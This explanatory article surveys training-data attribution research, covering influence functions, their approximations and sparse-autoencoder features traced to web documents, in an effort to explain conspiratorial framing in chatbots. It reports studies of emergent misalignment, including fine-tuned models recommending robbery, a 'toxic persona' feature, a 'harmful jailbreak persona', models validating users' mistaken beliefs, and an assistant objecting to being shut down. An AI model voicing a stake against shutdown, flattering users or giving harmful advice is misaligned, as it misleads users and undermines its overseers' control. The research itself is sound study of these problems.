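A model's loss on a piece of text is low when the model gives that text a high probability. The gradient of the loss is a list with one number for each of the model's parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. Each number shows how quickly the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The formula follows in four steps:

1. At the end of training, the gradients of all the training documents average to zero, because no small change to the parameters would reduce the average loss any further.
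2. Giving one document a little extra weight, w, upsets this balance. The average gradient becomes w × g(document), so the parameters have to move until it is zero again.
3. How far they move depends on the curvature of the training loss, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. A table called the Hessian, H, records it. The balance returns when H × movement + w × g(document) = 0, so the movement is −w × H⁻¹ × g(document). Multiplying by H⁻¹, the inverse Hessian, amounts to dividing by the curvature.
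4. Removing one of n documents takes away its weight of 1/n, so w = −1/n. Multiplying the resulting movement by the gradient of the output's loss gives the change in that loss:

change in the output's loss ≈ (1/n) × g(output) × H⁻¹ × g(document)

A positive result means that removing the document would make the output less likely.

The document's gradient shows which parameters the document affects, and the output's gradient shows which ones the output depends on. The inverse Hessian adjusts for how strongly the rest of the data constrains those parameters. Removing one document hardly changes how the model uses "the", which appears in almost every document, but removing one of the few that contain a rare surname can greatly change how the model uses that name. According to *Steering by Influence* (2026), this correction favours influence on a specific concept over changes that disturb the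 whole model.

### A case small enough to check

Suppose a model has a single parameter, its estimate of the average of 1, 2 and 9. If the loss on each number is half the squared distance from the estimate, training sets the estimate to 4, the mean. The curvature is 1, and the gradient for the number 9 is 4 − 9 = −5. The formula predicts that removing 9 will move the estimate by ⅓ × −5, or about −1.67, to 2.33, but retraining on 1 and 2 would move it to their mean, 1.5.

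The prediction is too small because it uses the curvature with 9 still in the data. Without 9, the curvature is only two-thirds as large, so the estimate actually moves by 1.67 ÷ ⅔, or 2.5.

Suppose the output of interest is the number 8. The model's loss on it is 8 (half the square of 4), and the gradient is 4 − 8 = −4. The table compares the formula's predictions with the results of retraining.

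| Number removed | Predicted estimate | True estimate | Predicted change in loss on 8 | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.50 | −4.0 | −4.9 |
| 2 | 4.67 | 5.00 | −2.7 | −3.5 |
| 9 | 2.33 | 1.50 | +6.7 | +13.1 |

The formula correctly identifies 9 as the only number that supports the output, and it puts the three in the right order. But it predicts only about half the effect of removing 9.

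The error in the estimate shrinks as the amount of data grows. If the model averaged a million numbers, the predicted shift from removing one would be off by one part in a million. The error is larger when a researcher removes a large group. If the group makes up a tenth of the data, the formula predicts only 90% of the true shift. Neural networks have another source of error, because the curvature of their loss changes as the parameters change.

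### Approximations for large models

A model with 7 billion parameters has a Hessian with 49 quintillion entries, far too many to store, let alone invert. Researchers use several substitutes:

- Gradient similarity ignores the curvature. It gives a document a high score if its gradient points in much the same direction as the output's gradient.
- TrackStar estimates the curvature from how gradients vary across documents and test questions, and gives less weight to directions that many of them share, such as those that reflect the format of the questions. It also scales every gradient to the same length, because long, repetitive documents would otherwise dominate the ranking.
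- K-FAC treats each layer of the network separately and replaces its curvature table with two small ones, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, this reduces 256 trillion entries to 32 million.
- EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but measures the curvature along each of them directly.

Even with these shortcuts, a researcher needs a gradient for every document. TrackStar, introduced in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024), compressed each gradient to 65,536 numbers, but the index for 365 million passages still took up 87 terabytes. Without such an index, ranking all the pretraining data for a single question takes about as much computation as pretraining did, according to *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning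 in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024). Most studies therefore score only a sample of the data.

### From shared words to shared themes

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, were the first to use EK-FAC on large language models. They studied four base models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters and scored at least 10 million training passages for most questions. These models are now mainly of historical interest, but the study provides the best evidence so far that influence scores can detect a genre.

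In one test, an assistant objected to being shut down. For the smallest model, the top 20 passages shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the top passage came from a science fiction story in which a computer called Hal asks the crew to stay, and another described a man close to death in a desert.

Another test is closer to conspiratorial framing. A user claimed to have a condition that made true statements read as false, so the assistant wrote that Justin Bieber was the prime minister of Canada. For the smallest model, the 50 passages ranked most influential all contained keywords from the answer, such as the band name Nickelback. The largest model's top 50 contained political satire, fake news articles and parodies of public figures. If the method can trace a satirical answer to satire, it might also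 trace a suspicious one to thrillers or conspiracy forums.

Grosse and colleagues found that no single passage accounted for much of any answer, except when the model was reciting a famous text such as the Gettysburg Address. In one of the larger models, the top 1% of passages supplied between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the question. They concluded that the model had learned its typical answers from many passages together.

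The researchers judged the matches by reading them and didn't retrain any of these models to check. They also scored only pretraining text, and note that their results show how the base model became able to give an answer, not why the finished assistant gave that answer instead of another. For conspiratorial language, the method could therefore find sources of the style but not a reward that favoured it.

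### Stating a fact and influencing an answer

Chang and colleagues tested whether the most influential passages for a fact were also the ones that stated it. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4 and searched all of it for the sources of 5,415 facts. BM25, the word-overlap formula that OLMoTrace also uses, put a passage stating the fact in its top ten 84.5% of the time, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar.

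The researchers then trained the finished model for one more step on each retrieved passage. The passages TrackStar retrieved raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for BM25's. This test somewhat favours TrackStar, because an influence score estimates roughly the effect of one extra training step. Still, in a smaller search limited to Wikipedia sentences, the sentences TrackStar retrieved had more effect than sentences known to state the fact.

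Many of the influential passages made the correct answer easier to guess without stating it. TrackStar's top passage for the question of where Alemayehu Shumye died was about someone else with the same first name. It may have taught the model to associate the name with Ethiopia, which would make the correct answer, Addis Ababa, more likely. Similarly, a passage could make a chatbot more likely to blame the CIA for an event without mentioning that event. Influential passages stated the fact more often as the models grew and trained for longer, so the gap between influencing an answer and stating it may be smaller in current models.

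Ruis and colleagues compared factual questions with simple mathematics. They used two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and scored 5 million pretraining documents with EK-FAC. For factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one, which was given more obscure questions. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7% and zero, even though the sample contained many of the intermediate answers.

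A document that influenced the answer to one question about the slope of a line tended to influence answers to others that used the same method with different numbers. Many of the most influential documents explained how to calculate a slope or contained code to do it. Individual documents had less influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones.

The 5 million documents sampled are a small part of the pretraining data, so the sample might be missing the documents that mattered for mathematics. Ruis and colleagues reply that the top documents were clearly relevant, and that the pattern mostly disappeared when they used similar-looking questions that required no reasoning. These findings make it less likely that important documents were missed, but don't rule it out.

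### Testing the scores by removing text

A document that looks relevant to an output didn't necessarily influence it, and until recently nobody had tested influence scores on pretraining data whose effect was already known. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) did so in *Under the Influence*. They trained one model on all the data and another without any of the text they could find that had a certain property, such as a grammatical pattern, to confirm that the model had learned the pattern from that text. Then they checked whether the influence scores for the model trained on all the data identified the text they had removed.

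They studied four grammatical patterns, using pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they followed the rule. They also studied facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. To remove that fact, they deleted every sentence that mentioned both Warsaw and Poland, along with sentences that mentioned only one of the two if that name was fairly rare. They trained GPT-2-style models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Even the largest of these amounts was about a thousandth of what Olmo 3 used.

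Removing the text lowered accuracy more for grammar than for facts. On sentences like "I'm not playing anymore", the largest model's accuracy fell from 86% to 54%, close to guessing. For facts with at least ten supporting sentences, accuracy fell only from 18.8% to 15.1% in a model trained on a general collection called Common Corpus, and from 20.5% to 17.3% in one trained on Wikipedia. The researchers therefore limited the final step to cases that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. For facts, this left 52 cases for Common Corpus and 261 for Wikipedia.

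They ranked training sentences by how much more each one influenced the correct version of a test sentence than the incorrect one. The table compares the best result from three methods (gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC) with BM25's.

| Property | Correct and incorrect versions | Share of top ten with the property | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity words after "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 86% | Worse |
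| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | Up to 51% | Worse |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | 35% | Worse |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | 26% | Worse |

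BM25's perfect score on reflexive pronouns isn't surprising, since the two versions differ only in a word like "himself", which is easy to search for. Its poor scores on facts are partly due to the test. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so BM25 gave high scores to any sentence about France. It did much better when the researchers ranked sentences by the correct version alone, which is closer to how someone would search in practice.

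Even 26% is far better than chance, because the sentences about any one fact were a tiny part of the 5 million or more the researchers scored. Many of the misses were also related to the property. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two names, and 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." For reflexive pronouns, a sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" could plausibly help the model choose "himself".

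These misses may be real influences. Sindlinger and colleagues describe a parallel study in which William Dai and others removed influential sentences that a grammar filter had missed, which lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of sentences at random. A score of 30% therefore doesn't mean that the other 70% of the results were wrong. But it would usually be a mistake to treat the top ten as a list of sentences containing the pattern.

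K-FAC worked best for grammar and TrackStar for facts, while gradient similarity was consistently the weakest method. All the results come from small models, each trained only once, and the researchers chose properties that a model would plausibly learn from specific sentences. Larger models may rely on more abstract matches, as Grosse and colleagues found, but nobody has repeated this removal test on a large model.

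### Unfinished and random training

The derivation assumes that training continues until the gradients cancel out, but developers usually stop earlier. A large network also has many equally good parameter settings, so the Hessian may have no inverse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that the original formula performs poorly in practice.

The usual fix is to use a simplified version of the curvature and add a small constant to it, so that an inverse always exists. Grosse and colleagues, following *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), explain that the score then approximates the effect of adjusting the finished model to fit one document better or worse, rather than the effect of full retraining. The adjustment penalises changes to the model's parameters and its other predictions. Grosse and colleagues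 checked EK-FAC against this adjustment, so their check can't show whether the scores match the effect of leaving a document out of training from the beginning.

Two training runs on the same data can also produce different models, because the initial parameters and the order of the documents are random. The difference that one document makes may be smaller than the difference between runs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore predicts how a document changes the distribution of outputs across many runs. The paper found that some training examples greatly change that distribution without necessarily changing its average. It also showed that influence functions follow from this approach without the usual assumptions about the shape of the loss. This gives influence functions a better theoretical basis, but doesn't make a score from one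 run reliable.

Some newer methods estimate influence by tracking the model throughout training instead of examining only the final model. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) checked such methods against actual retraining with one example left out of one training step. Existing methods assumed plain gradient descent, but most current models are trained with AdamW, which also keeps running averages of earlier gradients. In one test on GPT-2, accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation between estimated and true effects from 0.37 to 0.73, where 1 is a perfect ranking. When they fine-tuned a small Llama model, the correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest learning rate (the size of each training step) and from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest.

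These are large improvements, but the errors grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps left in training. Pretraining a commercial model takes far more steps than any of these tests did, so the estimates would probably be worst for documents that appeared early in training.

The kinds of documents that most influence a model may also change during training. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru et al., 2026) used saved copies of the Pythia models to measure how far each example moved a model toward its final parameters. Literature contributed more to this movement early in training, and scientific and technical text contributed more later. The method does not measure influence on any particular behaviour. But if models learn to tell stories early, scores from the finished model alone could understate the contribution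 of fiction. That would matter for testing the idea that conspiratorial language comes from storytelling.

### Duplicates and groups

Conspiracy theories appear on many pages in slightly different words, which is a difficult case for influence scores. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested this case by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents the model had learned each one from. They measured recall, the share of those documents that a method ranked at the top.

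In the task where the methods did best, EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.70 with one document per fact to 0.45 with fifty. The recall of TRAK, a method similar to TrackStar, fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. Adding irrelevant documents that copied the format of the test questions reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero. BM25 did well throughout, helped by the distinctive names in the invented facts.

Yu and colleagues found that the evidence in a document was usually concentrated in a few tokens, and that averaging over the whole document obscured it. The standard loss makes this worse because a token's gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 99%, the standard gradient is a hundredth of the gradient from an alternative loss based on the odds. Using that loss and counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage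 points.

This may matter for stock phrases. After "they don't want you to", a model can probably predict "know" with confidence, so the standard method would give that word little weight even in a document that helped the model learn the phrase.

Adding up the scores of duplicates doesn't help either, because the total doesn't equal the effect of removing the whole group (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026, *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*).

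### Acting on the scores

If influence scores are accurate, removing high-scoring documents should change the model's behaviour. The evidence is mixed. Ruis and colleagues removed the most influential examples from a 7-billion-parameter model's fine-tuning data, and its accuracy at reasoning and reading comprehension fell more than when they removed examples at random. But Li, Zhao and colleagues found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blamed approximation errors, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and the fact that a change in a model's parameters doesn't always change its behaviour.

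Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared ways of using the same influence scores to change how often a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. For four open models, they ranked the fine-tuning examples by influence on this behaviour and selected the top and bottom 2.5%. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to those predicted. Rewriting the answers in these examples changed the behaviour much more than deleting or doubling did, and more than rewriting randomly chosen examples.

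The scores were therefore useful to a developer choosing where to intervene. This doesn't show that the original examples caused the behaviour, because rewriting them adds new training material. Deleting the examples tests causation directly, and it had little effect.

Matlin and colleagues describe a study of toxic language, a related behaviour, in which Zachary Coalson and others scored the training data of a very small Pythia model. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. High scores had gone to toxic passages, but also to common function words and odd tokens in harmless documents. When the researchers suppressed about 2% of tokens instead of deleting whole documents, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its previous level. However,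 a few words can be enough to mark a passage as toxic, while conspiratorial framing often has no such telltale words.

### Why a style is harder to trace than a fact

Nobody has used influence functions to test whether a conspiratorial style is harder to trace than a fact, but these results from studies of other behaviour suggest that it would be much harder.

A rare fact may have only a handful of sources. If four documents mention the invented Inspector Varnham, each could have a large effect on whether the model knows the name. A suspicious tone could draw on millions of documents, including thrillers, forum posts and political speeches, much as the mathematical answers drew on many documents that showed the same method. Removing any one of them would change almost nothing, so each would score close to zero, and approximation errors could easily decide which documents ranked highest.

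An answer's subject also affects influence scores, which makes it harder to trace the answer's framing. For example, the gradient of the sentence "Ask yourself why the test results came out on a Friday night, and who would rather you didn't read them" reflects test results and Friday nights as well as suspicion. A laboratory's announcement might therefore score higher than a thriller. Matlin and colleagues similarly warn that a document's structure, source and wording can all produce the same score.

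The results are also hard to check. Sindlinger and colleagues could remove a grammatical pattern because a program could find almost every instance of it. Conspiratorial text is much harder to filter out, for the same reasons it is hard to count.

The satire that Grosse and colleagues found is a reason to keep trying the method, and their largest model was small by current standards. Researchers could also adapt the paired sentences from Sindlinger and colleagues by writing conspiratorial and neutral versions of the same answer on a hundred unrelated subjects, then looking for documents that consistently had more influence on the conspiratorial version. The effects of the subjects would then largely cancel out. Another approach, Concept Influence, scores documents against a concept inside the model instead of the exact words of an answer.

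If the same kinds of document kept appearing, the researchers could remove them as a group and retrain a small model to see whether its tone changed. Even a clear result would apply only to text that the model learned to predict, and attribution in reinforcement learning needs different methods.

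## Tracing internal features back to documents

To separate an answer's framing from its subject, researchers can look for a feature, a direction in the model's internal activity that tends to correspond to a recognisable concept or style. They find a feature that drives the conspiratorial framing, then search a collection of text for the documents that activate it most strongly.

Researchers have taken both steps for malicious answers and for answers that wrongly endorse a user's beliefs, but only the first step for conspiratorial language.

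### Splitting a model's activity into features

For every token, each layer of a language model produces a list of thousands of numbers. A single number is hard to interpret because it tends to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that describes the list in terms of features. Its first half converts the list into a much longer one in which almost every entry is zero. Its second half gives each entry a direction of its own and adds up the active ones to rebuild the original list:

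rebuilt activity = constant + strength₁ × direction₁ + strength₂ × direction₂ + …

Training makes the rebuilt list as accurate as possible while keeping the number of active features small. For the question "Who paid for the tests?", for example, the active features might correspond to money, laboratories and suspicion. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, using 136 billion tokens of pretraining data. The autoencoder had 2.1 million features and used 64 active features for each token.

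The autoencoder's features come without names, so researchers label each one by reading the passages that activate it most strongly, or by asking a language model to read them. The label is a guess about what the passages have in common.

Steering tests whether a feature affects what the model writes. While the model runs, researchers add a multiple of the feature's direction to its activity:

new activity = activity + α × direction

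A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α weakens it. If strengthening a feature makes an ordinary model hint at cover-ups, and weakening it makes a conspiratorial model stop, the feature has a causal effect on the behaviour. If α is too large, the model produces nonsense, so Wang and colleagues allowed at most 10% of answers to be incoherent.

### Features for conspiracy theories and suspicion

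Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the most direct attempt to steer a model toward conspiracy theories, in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*. They wrote ten conspiratorial phrases, such as "The deep state" and "Connect the dots", and ten contrasting ones about subjects such as fact-checking and the weather. They measured which features of Gemma 2 9B were more active on the conspiratorial phrases, dropped those that were also active on a lot of ordinary text, and combined the strongest remaining features into one direction.

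The labels of the strongest features included government and intelligence agencies, political correctness, corruption, and the word "the", but none mentioned conspiracy theories. Steering with the combined direction made the model complete "I think" with claims, including one that the FBI had captured a "Super-Being" from an alien craft.

GPT-4o-mini rated the completions for conspiratorial content and for coherence, and the researchers multiplied the two ratings to get a score between 0 and 1. The combined direction scored 0.41, compared with 0.28 for a single relevant feature. A simpler method, which used no autoencoder, only the average difference in the model's raw activity, scored 0.42.

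Conspiratorial writing may therefore be spread over several features in this model. If so, a search for documents would have to start from a combination of them. But the autoencoder had only 16,384 features, and a larger one might have a feature specifically for conspiracy theories. The published samples are also nearly all about aliens, a topic mentioned in one of the ten phrases. This is better evidence about asserting conspiracy theories than about conspiratorial framing.

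*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studied suspicion in people and models. Both were given two ambiguous stories, one about a surge in emails and a promotion decision, the other about business owners' visits and a rise in prices. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means "uncertain", people rated the connection between the events at 4.34 on average and nine models rated it at 5.37. A rating above 4 isn't necessarily a mistake, since it's reasonable to wonder whether business owners who met had agreed to raise prices.

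The researchers then added a reminder to consider uncertainty and recorded which features changed. Features related to weighing evidence and acknowledging uncertainty became more active, while features related to the details of the stories became less active. When the researchers reproduced the ten largest changes by steering three open models without the reminder, the ratings fell by 8.2% to 24.6%.

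Some conspiratorial answers may arise because a feature for caution is inactive, rather than because a feature for suspicion is active. If so, searching for documents that activate the caution feature would turn up examples of careful reasoning, but it wouldn't explain why the model failed to use them.

### The "toxic persona" feature

Wang and colleagues went on to look at documents, but they studied a related behaviour called emergent misalignment, in which a model behaves harmfully in many contexts after training on a narrow set of bad examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice on a single subject. After training on bad car maintenance advice, the model suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

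They used 44 test questions to compare the activity of the model's features before and after fine-tuning, then steered with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most. The feature with the strongest effect, which they called the "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. Weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

The passages that activated this feature most strongly were mainly toxic speech by morally questionable people, including a transcript of captured airmen joking about their wartime attacks. Several of the other nine most effective features responded to sarcasm or fan fiction. None of the ten labels mentioned conspiracy theories.

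Because the autoencoder learned its features from the base model, the toxic persona probably formed in pretraining. Fine-tuning on bad advice then made the model use it more. This fits the view that a model learns many characters in pretraining and later training selects among them. However, the passages came from WebText, an open dataset from 2019, not from the data used to train the autoencoder. They activate the feature, but GPT-4o may never have been trained on them.

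### One feature for misalignment and unwarranted agreement

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning requires two closely related models, and the features that change most may not cause the behaviour. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) instead used pairs of answers from a single model. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt, but only one showed the unwanted behaviour.

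Their method estimates how much a feature contributed to an answer by asking what would happen if its strength returned to its average over many prompts. The direct way to find out is to make that change, run the model again and see how much the loss on the answer rises. With about 2 million features, this would take far too long. They approximated the result using the slope of the loss, which is how quickly it changes as the feature gets stronger:

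rise in loss ≈ −slope × (strength on this prompt − average strength)

One gradient calculation gives the slopes for all the features. The formula is a first-order approximation, so it assumes the slope is constant between the two strengths and can be badly wrong if the slope changes.

As an invented example, suppose a feature has a strength of 5 on a prompt and an average strength of 1, and each additional unit lowers the loss on a flattering answer by 0.02. Returning the feature to its average would raise that loss by about 0.02 × 4 = 0.08, making the flattering answer about 8% less likely. If each additional unit raises the loss on a balanced answer by 0.01, the same change would lower that loss by 0.04. The feature's score for this pair is 0.08 − (−0.04) = 0.12. Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged such scores over the tokens of each prompt and over all the pairs. The resulting score is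 less affected by whatever the two answers have in common, including their subject.

The method was applied to two models. One had become misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information and supplied 35 pairs of answers. The other sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have and supplied 148 pairs. In both cases, the 100 highest-scoring features included more that could change the behaviour when steered than did the 100 features whose activity differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one.

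The same feature had the highest score in both cases. It was also the most effective for steering an aligned model, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The words most closely associated with its direction included "outrage", "screaming" and "revolt". GPT-5 described the WebText passages that activated it most strongly as long political arguments and "emotionally charged public commentary". Steering with it produced aggressive, incendiary text, so the researchers called it the "provocative" feature.

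Of all the features researchers have connected to documents, this one comes closest to explaining conspiratorial language. Validating a user's mistaken beliefs is much like endorsing a suspicion, and heated political argument often accuses powerful people of hiding something. But the researchers don't report whether any of the 148 pairs involved conspiracy theories, and an angry article about parking charges might activate the feature as strongly as one about a cover-up.

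The passages, which again came from WebText, show which text activates the feature most strongly. They also don't identify the text from which the model learned the feature. Even if the model did learn this style from political commentary, it may have learned from something else to use the style when a user wants agreement.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) describes a feature that makes this distinction easier to see. It activates most strongly on web pages containing instructions and consumer advice. In conversations, it is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Fine-tuning on bad advice weakened the feature, and strengthening it again reduced misalignment to below 1%. The model could have learned the tone of advice from such pages, but ordinary web pages don't contain the marker, so post-training probably taught it to use that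 tone whenever it answers.

### Influence on a concept

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, combined features with influence functions. Their method replaces the answer's gradient in the influence formula with the gradient of a concept's strength on a test example:

change in the concept's strength ≈ (1/n) × g(concept) × H⁻¹ × g(document)

A negative result means removing the document would weaken the concept. The concept can be a sparse autoencoder feature or any other direction in the model's activity. Scoring documents against a direction for suspicion could therefore give less weight to those that merely share an answer's subject.

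The researchers tested this by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mixtures of harmless and harmful examples, which they ranked using a direction for an "evil" trait. Retraining without the highest-ranked examples made the model less evil, and training on only those examples made it more evil. Concept Influence was more effective than ordinary influence functions. With a dataset of insecure code, training on everything gave an evil score of about 1 out of 100, while training on a small selected part gave a score about ten times higher.

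In one test, the fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon, and also mentioned identity checks and free speech laws. The researchers grouped the training examples by the features each one activated and looked for the most influential groups. Under ordinary influence functions, these groups had features for legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while under Concept Influence they had features for slavery and oppression, crime, apocalyptic themes and conspiracy theories.

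This is evidence, from only one example, that the method can distinguish the character of an answer from its incidental details. It also connects conspiracy theories to behaviour in the opposite direction from the one of interest here, because training examples that activated the conspiracy feature contributed to an evil answer that wasn't conspiratorial. All the training examples came from a fine-tuning dataset of deliberately abnormal opinions, so the test doesn't trace anything to pretraining.

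### Villains, blogs and opinion posts

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) is the most complete attempt to connect features to web documents. It covers Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. After fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions between 17% and 35% of the time.

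The researchers compared each fine-tuned model with one trained on good advice from the same field. They selected 126 of the features that differed most, choosing ones that seemed relevant, such as those for manipulation, sarcasm or attempts to bypass a chatbot's rules. Steering with 25 of them made an aligned model misaligned. The strongest was a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3, which produced misaligned answers 62% of the time. The researchers also steered each of the other three models with 50 randomly chosen features. The best coherent results for these averaged 0.2% misalignment or less, compared with 2% to 5% for the selected features, so the effect wasn't just a result of disturbing the model.

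None of the companies has published its pretraining data, so the researchers used one million web documents from Dolma 3 as a proxy corpus. They ran each document through the model and averaged the activity of each of 23 features over all the document's tokens. For each feature, they then examined the 1,000 documents with the highest averages.

Many of the top documents were blogs, opinion posts on political or moral subjects, and fan pages about fictional characters. Common themes included villains, domination, and first-person accounts of abuse. Sarcasm features activated on documents about many subjects that shared a mocking or cynical tone. For some features, no subject accounted for more than 10% of the top documents. A feature for suspicion might be similarly hard to connect to any one kind of website.

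These results don't show how much each kind of writing contributed, even to the proxy corpus. The researchers took the same number of documents from each of 24 subject categories, which overrepresented rare subjects and underrepresented common ones.

They then tested whether training on the documents could make a model misaligned. They took the top 50,000 documents for one feature in each of three models and used language models to select 1,000 for training. In one version, GPT-4o-mini turned the documents into answers while preserving their content and tone. In another, it wrote a new question and answer inspired by each document. The table shows the share of misaligned answers for the two Gemma models. Every training run in the table used 1,000 question-and-answer pairs and the same learning rate.

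| Training examples | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written documents, reformatted | 2.29% | 4.58% |
| Synthetic pairs from the model's own top documents | 6.25% | 10.42% |
| Synthetic pairs from the other model's top documents | 8.33% | 5.83% |
| Synthetic pairs from random documents | 3.75% | 3.96% |

Training on the human-written documents mostly made the models incoherent, with 73% of Gemma 2's answers and 32% of Gemma 3's not making sense. With synthetic pairs from either set of top documents, only 10% to 16% of answers were incoherent. A lower learning rate reduced the incoherence caused by the human-written documents, but also left almost no misalignment. Gemma 2 reached 10.83% misalignment when trained at a lower learning rate on pairs from Gemma 3's documents, so the effect wasn't limited to the model whose feature was used to find the documents.

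Vetter and colleagues conclude that the documents' content caused more of the misalignment than the question-and-answer format or the synthetic phrasing did. This is true of Gemma 3, where random documents produced 3.96 of the 10.42 percentage points, but not of Gemma 2, where they produced 3.75 of the 6.25. The comparison also doesn't show that features are an especially good way to choose documents, because any search for stories about cruelty might have produced equally harmful pairs.

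The failure of the human-written documents is only weak evidence that such text is harmless in pretraining, because training a finished assistant on 1,000 web pages is very different from training a new model on billions. Wang and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained GPT-4o on human-written answers. Misalignment appeared mainly alongside incoherence, and the toxic persona was barely active. When GPT-4o lightly rewrote the answers, training on them caused less misalignment and less incoherence. Human writing may disrupt an assistant simply because it differs from what the assistant would have written.

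Vetter and colleagues suggest that the synthetic pairs connected the model's role as an assistant to a character it had learned in pretraining. A conspiratorial character could enter a chatbot's answers in the same way, but none of their tests measured conspiratorial language.

### Activating a feature and teaching it

A page published today can strongly activate a feature in a model that finished training last year, so activation doesn't establish that the model learned anything from a document. Vetter and colleagues describe their results as correlational.

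Kowal and colleagues derive an activation ranking from the full Concept Influence formula by ignoring the curvature of the loss, how a change made by one document carries over to other text, and what the model would already have written. The last omission matters because a document can activate a feature strongly and still teach the model almost nothing if the model could already predict the text.

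The simplified method ranked 1,000 fine-tuning examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence. It worked well when the training examples resembled the test questions, but when the training examples were mathematical mistakes, it sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful ones. Pretraining documents usually look very different from chatbot conversations, so similar failures are likely.

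Vetter and colleagues found that training on a feature's top 1,000 documents strengthened that feature in 21 of 23 cases, so the activation rankings contain some information about the effects of training. However, the models already had these features, so the result doesn't show that the documents created them.

The documents that activate a feature most strongly may also account for only a small part of what the model learned. Suppose a document's effect on the model were proportional to its activation, and the next 29,000 documents activated the feature a fifth as strongly as the top 1,000. Together, those 29,000 would have had almost six times the effect of the top 1,000. Mildly suspicious writing could likewise have a larger total effect than openly conspiratorial websites if there is much more of it.

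Some features may not result from training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on models whose parameters were random. In many cases, a language model could describe the resulting features about as accurately as those of a trained model. Documents activated these features even though the random models had not been trained on any. However, most of the features responded to only one or a few tokens, while features in the later layers of trained models were more abstract. The provocative feature responds to long political arguments, so it is unlikely to have arisen without training.

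The boundaries between features are less certain. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that autoencoders trained on the same part of Llama 3 8B from different random starting points shared only 30% of their features. Another autoencoder might divide the provocative feature into several narrower ones, each with different top documents. A researcher could be more confident in a source that appeared across several autoencoders.

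Researchers have to change a model's training to find out what taught it something. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, did this for induction heads, components that help a model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in the text. They adapted influence functions to find the training examples that contributed most to these components, then retrained Pythia models with up to 160 million parameters. Induction heads developed later when the most influential examples, at most 10% of the total, were removed, and earlier when they were repeated. Removing or repeating random examples had almost no effect.

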